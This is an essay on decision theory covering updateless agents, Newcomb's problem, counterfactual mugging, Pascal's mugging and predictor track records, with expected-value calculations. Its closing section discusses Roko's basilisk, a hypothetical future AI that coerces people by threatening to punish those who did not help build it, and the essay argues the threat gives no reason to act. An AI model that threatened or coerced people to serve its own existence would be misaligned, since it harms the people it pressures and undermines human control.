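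In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that updateless agents refuse to learn. He says they learn by reacting to new information as their past selves would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but replies that the past self still has to decide which future information its actions may depend on. Allowing more dependence lets the agent respond better in some situations but lets others exploit it in different ones, and no rule for balancing the two works for every prior.

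No one can list the possible predictors beforehand, either. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and most people's earlier selves had never heard of Omega. *Open-minded updatelessness* studies agents that become aware of new possibilities over time. It shows that, in general, such an agent can't both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and be safe from exploitation by those who choose what to make it aware of. Describing Nomega to such an agent is a small attempt at this kind of exploitation. The paper favours following the best policy by the revised prior, and accepts that its agent is sometimes exploitable.

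*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of these choices as something like cooperation with one's past self. This is an attractive explanation of why Alice should hide her low card, since she could have planned to do so before the deal. It gives much less support to paying an unforeseen Omega, because one's past self made no plan for that case.

### What a track record changes

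In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a record, and it doesn't have to be very good. Let R be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice a person makes. The expected payoffs, given each choice, are

one box: R × $1,000,000,

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000.

Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has the larger expected payoff if R, the probability that the predictor is correct, is above 0.5005. Counterfactual mugging has a similar threshold. Paying Omega is the better policy when 10,000R − 100 exceeds 10,000(1 − R), so R has to be above 0.505.

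It would take about four million games to tell an accuracy of 50.05 per cent from coin-flipping with reasonable confidence. But a predictor that got 60 out of 100 games right would give about equally strong evidence of skill. A real predictor could therefore show within an afternoon that it deserved to be taken seriously, whereas a predictor one has not met has no record of correct predictions.

A track record also rules out most liars. Let l be the probability that an impostor appears with a story as convincing as Omega's. Leaving Nomega aside, a policy of paying is then worth (4,950 × o) − (100 × l), so paying is worthwhile only if there are fewer than about 50 such impostors for each Omega. If the only evidence were the agent's own word, there would be vastly more. A participant in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging* objects that someone who seems to meet Omega, and hears it ask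 for a murder instead of $100, is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. The suggested remedy is to imagine a world in which people have long watched Omega keep promises like this.

Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works, so knowing the size of the threshold isn't enough to decide. The predictor might just sort people into groups. Suppose four-fifths of the participants belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. Neal shows that a predictor who knows only this can be right 77 per cent of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. At that accuracy, people who take one box get $770,000 on average and people who take both get $231,000. Neal still recommends taking both boxes, because a person's background influences both the prediction and the choice, and taking one box doesn't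 change that background.

To support this, Neal describes a version in which the predictor studies a sample of people and then either fills everyone's second box or leaves them all empty. Two-boxers then always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though each participant can treat their own choice as evidence of what most people choose. Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that a participant's choice is still evidence about their own box, and that someone who doesn't know the predictor's method shouldn't decide as if they did. Neal's argument seems persuasive when the predictor's method is this crude.

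An accuracy of something like 99.99 per cent is different. Neal thinks a predictor could reach it only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would be conscious. Someone facing the boxes then can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulation. If they are the simulation, choosing one box puts a million dollars in the real box, and if they are real, it costs $1,000. With even chances, choosing one box is better by

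(½ × $1,000,000) − (½ × $1,000) = $499,500.

So even causal decision theory recommends one box, provided that the simulated person cares about the real one.

The same argument seems to apply to Omega's coin. If Omega predicts by simulation, a person who sees tails may be the simulation that Omega runs after heads, and paying may bring the real person $10,000, so an agent that updates has a reason to pay. But Nomega also has to work out how people would answer Omega, and if it does so by simulation, the person talking to Omega may be inside Nomega's simulation instead. With equal priors, and one such conversation in each row of the table, seeing tails doesn't rule out any row, and refusing is again worth $5,000 while paying is worth $2,475. Updating therefore offers less protection from predictors that can fake the evidence. A long public record would help a little, because Nomega would have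 to simulate the record as well.

### Muggers who know the policy

Even ordinary muggers can be predictors, since they can learn how people respond and choose their victims accordingly. One commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that if you give this mugger ten dollars, anyone can take ten more with the same story. A machine could be just as vulnerable. Miller and colleagues imagine an artificial intelligence that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over a few resources. Assigning the threat a probability of 10⁻¹² is enough to make the machine give in.

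A known policy of refusing removes much of the reason to make such threats. Suppose that a being with real powers would threaten Pascal with probability 10⁻¹⁶ if it expected him to pay, and that the threat is to take away 10¹⁸ happy days. If it can foresee that he will refuse, making the threat gains it nothing. Suppose that only one such being in a million would go ahead anyway and carry out the punishment. A policy of refusing then costs Pascal

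10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001 days,

while a policy of paying costs him a wallet, worth one day, for every liar who hears about it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports a similar result for a problem called counterfactual blackmail, in which an agent finds the best response if it chooses a policy instead of a single act.

However, this only makes the punishment a million times less likely. Even after allowing for deterrence, Pascal's expected loss from a threat to take 10³⁰ days is 100 million days. To be safe from threats of every size, he would have to be sure that no powerful being ever punishes people when it has nothing to gain. Yudkowsky comes close to saying this about rational agents in his comment on updatelessness, since an agent that punishes others for a sensible policy should end up worse off. But Pascal can't be certain that everyone outside the Matrix is rational.

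A mugger can also commit first. The discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down and the worst outcome is that neither does. If Pascal always gives way to muggers who have committed, he gives them a reason to commit, but if he never gives way, he will sometimes meet one who has committed as firmly as he has and will carry out the threat.

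Refusing threats doesn't protect against Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a reward. As *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, someone who ignores blackmail and accepts only trades that benefit both sides has no objection to a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet. Pascal worries that being known to pay attracts liars. That makes any offer less likely to be genuine, but a liar can offset this by promising more.

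A better policy is to pay only after a demonstration, as Mowshowitz would. A being that can give Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days can surely give him one in advance, and genuine benefactors have a reason to do so if everyone knows his policy. He loses only the gifts of benefactors who could prove themselves but won't. On any ordinary view that loss is small, though a fanatic would still have to consider how much those benefactors might have given.

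In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal plans ahead and halves the value of a promising offer because he might misjudge the mugger. He needs a larger discount if liars can choose their victims. Suppose that honest muggers approach people at random, while each liar searches through a million people for the most gullible. If Pascal is the most gullible of his million, a liar is a million times more likely to pick him than an honest mugger is, so he should divide his probability that the mugger is honest by about a million. This correction is still a fixed factor, so a promise a million times larger cancels it.

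### A threat from an imagined predictor

In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and hadn't helped to build it. Nobody had made this threat, but an AI that wanted to have existed sooner might carry it out so that the prospect of punishment would make people help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who look at it, because it seems to endanger only those who have heard of it.

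Once the machine exists, punishing anyone would use up resources and couldn't make it exist any sooner. It would punish people only if it were the kind of agent that sticks to a policy because of the policy's effect on those who predicted it. Those people would also have to predict it well. Omega can work out what a person would do, but a person today can't work out what an unbuilt machine would do, so they can't make their help depend on whether it would really punish them. The machine has no reason to adopt the policy if people would ignore it either way.

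One can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes people for giving in to this kind of threat, or one whose designers made sure it would never punish anybody. The basilisk would be worth acting on only if there were evidence that a machine with this policy was likely to exist, that it could find out what people had done and why, and that it was considerably more likely than machines with opposite policies. Roko's story gives no such evidence, and someone who refuses to act on such threats also removes the machine's only reason for making one.
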